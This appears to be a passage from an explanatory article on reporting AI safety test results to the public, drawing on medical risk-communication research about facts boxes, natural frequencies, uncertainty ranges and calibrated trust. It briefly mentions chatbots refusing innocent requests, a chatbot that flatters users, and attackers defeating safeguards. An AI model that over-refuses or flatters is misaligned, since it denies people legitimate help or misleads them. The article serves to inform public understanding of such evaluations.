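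Six weeks later, people remembered little from either format, scoring 29.8% with the box and 27.7% with the text. When they saw the same material again, the gap returned to 12 points. A table seems to help mainly while people can look at it, so developers should print it beside the claim rather than in an appendix.

Tables aren't always easier to understand than text. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, describes two studies of cancer prognosis in which people understood a table no better than text. In a third study, on ear infections, 85% of people answered correctly with a table and 72% with text. Perhaps tables help most when people have to compare two options, such as taking antibiotics or not.

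A facts box also puts benefits and harms side by side. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab that lists the lack of any meaningful benefit over a placebo next to the rates of brain swelling or bleeding. An equivalent box for a chatbot would show how often it answered harmful requests next to how often it refused innocent ones, which the developer in the example didn't test.

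### Counts, percentages and natural frequencies

People who write about risk often recommend "natural frequencies", or counts of people or events, but the evidence depends on what the term means. *Communicating health risks can be tricky* (O'Reilly, 2011) describes a review of 35 studies by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence. The review concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. In the same year, Woloshin and Schwartz reported the opposite from a trial of nearly 3,000 American adults, who saw drugs' benefits and harms in one of five number formats. According to NEJM, the average score was between 13 and 14 out of 18, which suggests the format made little difference.

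Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, argues that the two findings conflict because the researchers defined the term differently. In the original sense, natural frequencies help people combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of the requests a chatbot receives are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. To find out how many of the flagged requests are harmful, a reader who has only percentages needs Bayes' rule:

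P(harmful | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The same problem needs only addition and division when it is stated in counts. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. The filter flags 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 585 flagged requests, or about 15%, are harmful.

For a single failure rate, "1%" and "10 in 1,000" are probably about equally clear. Brick and colleagues advise against the form "1 in 100" because people understand it poorly. Someone comparing "1 in 50" with "1 in 80" might think "1 in 80" is the larger risk because 80 is the larger number.

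Counts can also mislead readers about the sample size. In the experiment by Brick and colleagues, about 120 of the 1,519 people who left comments wrote about the sample size, and many thought that "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 patients. A developer can avoid this by giving the real numbers, such as 20 of 2,000, and by labelling any converted figure as an estimate for "every 1,000 similar requests".

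Either format is probably clearer than a phrase such as "high harmless response rates", which Anthropic used in its summary for Claude Opus 5. *Presenting numeric information with percentages and descriptive risk labels* (Sinayev, Peters and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research in which people understood a drug's side effects better, and were more willing to take the drug, when they saw numbers.

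### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

A developer may worry that readers will take a range of figures as a sign of incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 4,249 people in four online experiments. In the first, some participants read that an official report had put British unemployment at 1,484,000. A control group saw only this estimate. Another group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

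Over the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. The sentence in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, one who saw the range and one who didn't, there is a 54% chance that the one who saw it trusts the number less. For the sentence in words, the chance is 65%.

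The researchers then tested the range on 1,531 readers of a real article on BBC News online. When the article gave an unemployment rate of 3.9% as "between 3.7% and 4.1%", readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change significantly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from an experiment with 10,519 people using COVID-19 figures. A range lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in the source.

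Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as more uncertain, so "an estimated 99%" would tell readers very little. People also thought a number was about equally uncertain when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its range. A developer should therefore explain whether the range matters. In the worked example, the range for self-harm is 6 to 18 answers in 100, and the chatbot needs fixing at either end.

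People can react in opposite ways to seeing a result given as a range, and an average can hide this. In several older studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

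The main doubt about an AI safety test is usually whether it resembles real use, and the experiments are a weaker guide to communicating that. Van der Bles and colleagues tested uncertainty about a number and left uncertainty about the quality of the evidence to future research. A developer can rarely quantify doubt about a test's realism, so it has to use words, as METR did in its note on the limitations of its time-horizon chart. Expressing uncertainty in words lowered trust most in the experiments, but the sentence that participants read gave no reason for the uncertainty. Readers might respond differently to a more specific statement, such as "We tested only single requests in English."

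### Do readers understand AI labels and summaries?

Recent studies of AI labels and cards provide some evidence, mostly from people who already work with AI. Several of the 16 people Fischer and colleagues interviewed misunderstood the prototype label. One thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely invents facts, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Another asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" The overall grade also confused many of them, because the label didn't explain how much each measurement counted. The general public would probably find the label even harder to understand.

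*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a longer report. The 235 participants included 105 ordinary members of the public. Developers gave the card a usability score of 67, compared with 59 for the report. People liked how quickly they could take in the card's main points, but some found it too simple for complex decisions. A usability score only measures how easy a document is to use, so a card that left out unfavorable facts might score even higher.

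*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a third format, which comes close to a plain-language summary of a system card. It shows the same test records in a research mode and a simpler summary mode. The summary names who reported the score, and if a developer hasn't published its test settings, it reads: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A developer writing its own summary has little reason to point out such gaps, so a standard template or an outside author may serve readers better. People interviewed about the cards praised them for saving time, but a comprehension test would be stronger evidence that readers understand them.

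Testing whether ordinary readers understand a facts box better than a system card would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give half of a group a page from a system card and the other half a facts box with the same content, then ask everyone how many harmful requests the model answered, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the safety test covered long conversations.

This much detail could overwhelm readers. The review of visual presentations found that people generally understood displays better when they contained less information. In the experiment by Brick and colleagues, 15% of those who left comments mentioned difficulty with the questions, mostly the maths, and many seemed distressed. But people can cope with a few well-chosen numbers. Dartmouth Medical School's *Inside the Box* (2007) reports that consumers could understand a clear table of drug data. A developer can put the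 headline and summary first, then the small table, and link to the full system card.

A single grade is brief, but it hides the judgements that went into it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes "AI nutrition labels" that sum up how models affect their users and link to the underlying conversations. The study tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and measured, among other things, how often each avoided harmful behaviour such as encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna comes second, with 66.3%, when every conversation counts equally, but drops to fourth, with 58.5%, when every benchmark counts equally, just behind Claude Sonnet 5 (59.3%) and Grok 4.6 (58.6%).

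Luna's answers were the same in both rankings, and neither way of counting is wrong. A letter grade would hide the choice of counting method, while a label with both figures would show that the three models are nearly tied. The links to conversations are also useful, because a parent who doubts the score can read what the chatbot said to a simulated teenager.

### What may not carry over from medicine

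Facts boxes don't fit every situation even within medicine. *Developing principles for sharing information about potential trial intervention benefits and harms* concluded that the boxes could not be applied directly to leaflets for people deciding whether to join a British clinical trial. AI products differ from approved drugs much more than trial treatments do.

Unlike the drug in a heartburn tablet, a chatbot can change overnight, so a box summarizing its test results needs a version number and a date. The box should expire after a major change, like the audit certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose. Even then, a company may make small changes without telling anyone, so the version on the box may not be the one a customer uses.

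Harms from drugs are also easier to count. Researchers can follow two groups of patients and record how many have a stroke. With chatbots, they mostly count answers in a test. Readers used to drug labels could easily mistake "20 of 2,000" answers for a count of injuries.

A drug box also compares people who took the drug with people who took a placebo or another drug. The right comparison for a chatbot depends on the decision. A parent might want to compare it with a rival chatbot, while a biosecurity official might want to compare its answers with what someone could find through a search engine. Drug trials have no equivalent of the attackers who try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

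### Matching the claim to the evidence

Developers could avoid many misunderstandings by claiming only what their tests support. Oh (2026), in *Position*, makes this case about AI researchers who call a model "state of the art" because it has the best average score on a set of tasks. Oh compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and checked three other things that readers may assume about the winner:

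- its lead was more than negligible compared with how much the gap varied from task to task;
- it won on more than 60% of the tasks;
- it would stay ahead if someone removed a fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one of these checks. Oh suggests writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead, and reporting how often the model won and by how much.

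The same rule applies to safety claims, although the leaderboards measured performance. The developer in the worked example can say that its chatbot answered 20 of 2,000 requests. It would need to run the same test on both versions to call the chatbot "safer than its predecessor", and would need evidence about how teenagers use the chatbot to call it "safe for teenagers".

Oh points to two tools that medicine developed for similar problems. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers must disclose about how they ran a trial. GRADE rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. This is useful for AI because weak evidence can sometimes justify a strong recommendation. For example, if a chatbot gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 test requests about self-harm, that is enough reason to fix it at once, even though 100 requests are a small sample of what real users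 write.

However, honest wording puts developers at a commercial disadvantage. Oh notes that researchers who hedge lose out to those who make bold claims, and wants conferences to enforce the rule for everyone. A developer that advertises "20 of 2,000" would likewise lose out to one that advertises "99% safe". Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every developer to have evidence for such claims, as the FTC's order now requires of Workado.

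Journalists can also check claims with their own tests. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) recommends that newsrooms design "fail tests" based on the tasks they care about. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it emphasised improved visual reasoning. CJR's writers found the model slightly better at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where a photo was taken. A reporter who ran only one of these tests could have written a misleading story about "visual reasoning".

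Newsroom tests are useful because reporters can verify the answers and readers can understand the tasks, but the tests are usually small. If a reporter asks a chatbot 20 questions and finds no errors, the chatbot's true error rate could still be about 14%. Good tests are also expensive, and 23 journalists at a workshop on a shared "news benchmark" found it hard to design one that suited newsrooms with different needs. A reporter should therefore describe a newsroom test using the same checklist as for a developer's test, including the number of questions.

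### Why higher trust is the wrong goal

If a product gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 requests about self-harm, people should trust it less for such conversations, even though the company may object that reports like these will reduce trust in its products. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, the facts box improved comprehension but did not change trust or treatment decisions. The researchers did not consider the lack of change a failure, because neither treatment was clearly right for everyone.

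Researchers can test whether a style of report helps people match their trust to a product's safety by using it to describe two products, one safer than the other. Suppose that after reading vague reports, 80% of people would let the safer AI agent manage their files, and 70% would let the riskier one. After reading clear reports, 75% would accept the safer agent and 40% the riskier one. Average trust has fallen from 75% to 57.5%, so a company that measured only the average would go back to the vague reports, even though the clear ones widened the gap between the two agents from 10 points to 35.

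The experiment with warnings about a flattering chatbot couldn't measure such a gap, because every participant used the same chatbot. The heartburn trial came closer to measuring one, because one of the two drugs worked better and the researchers could count how many people chose it.
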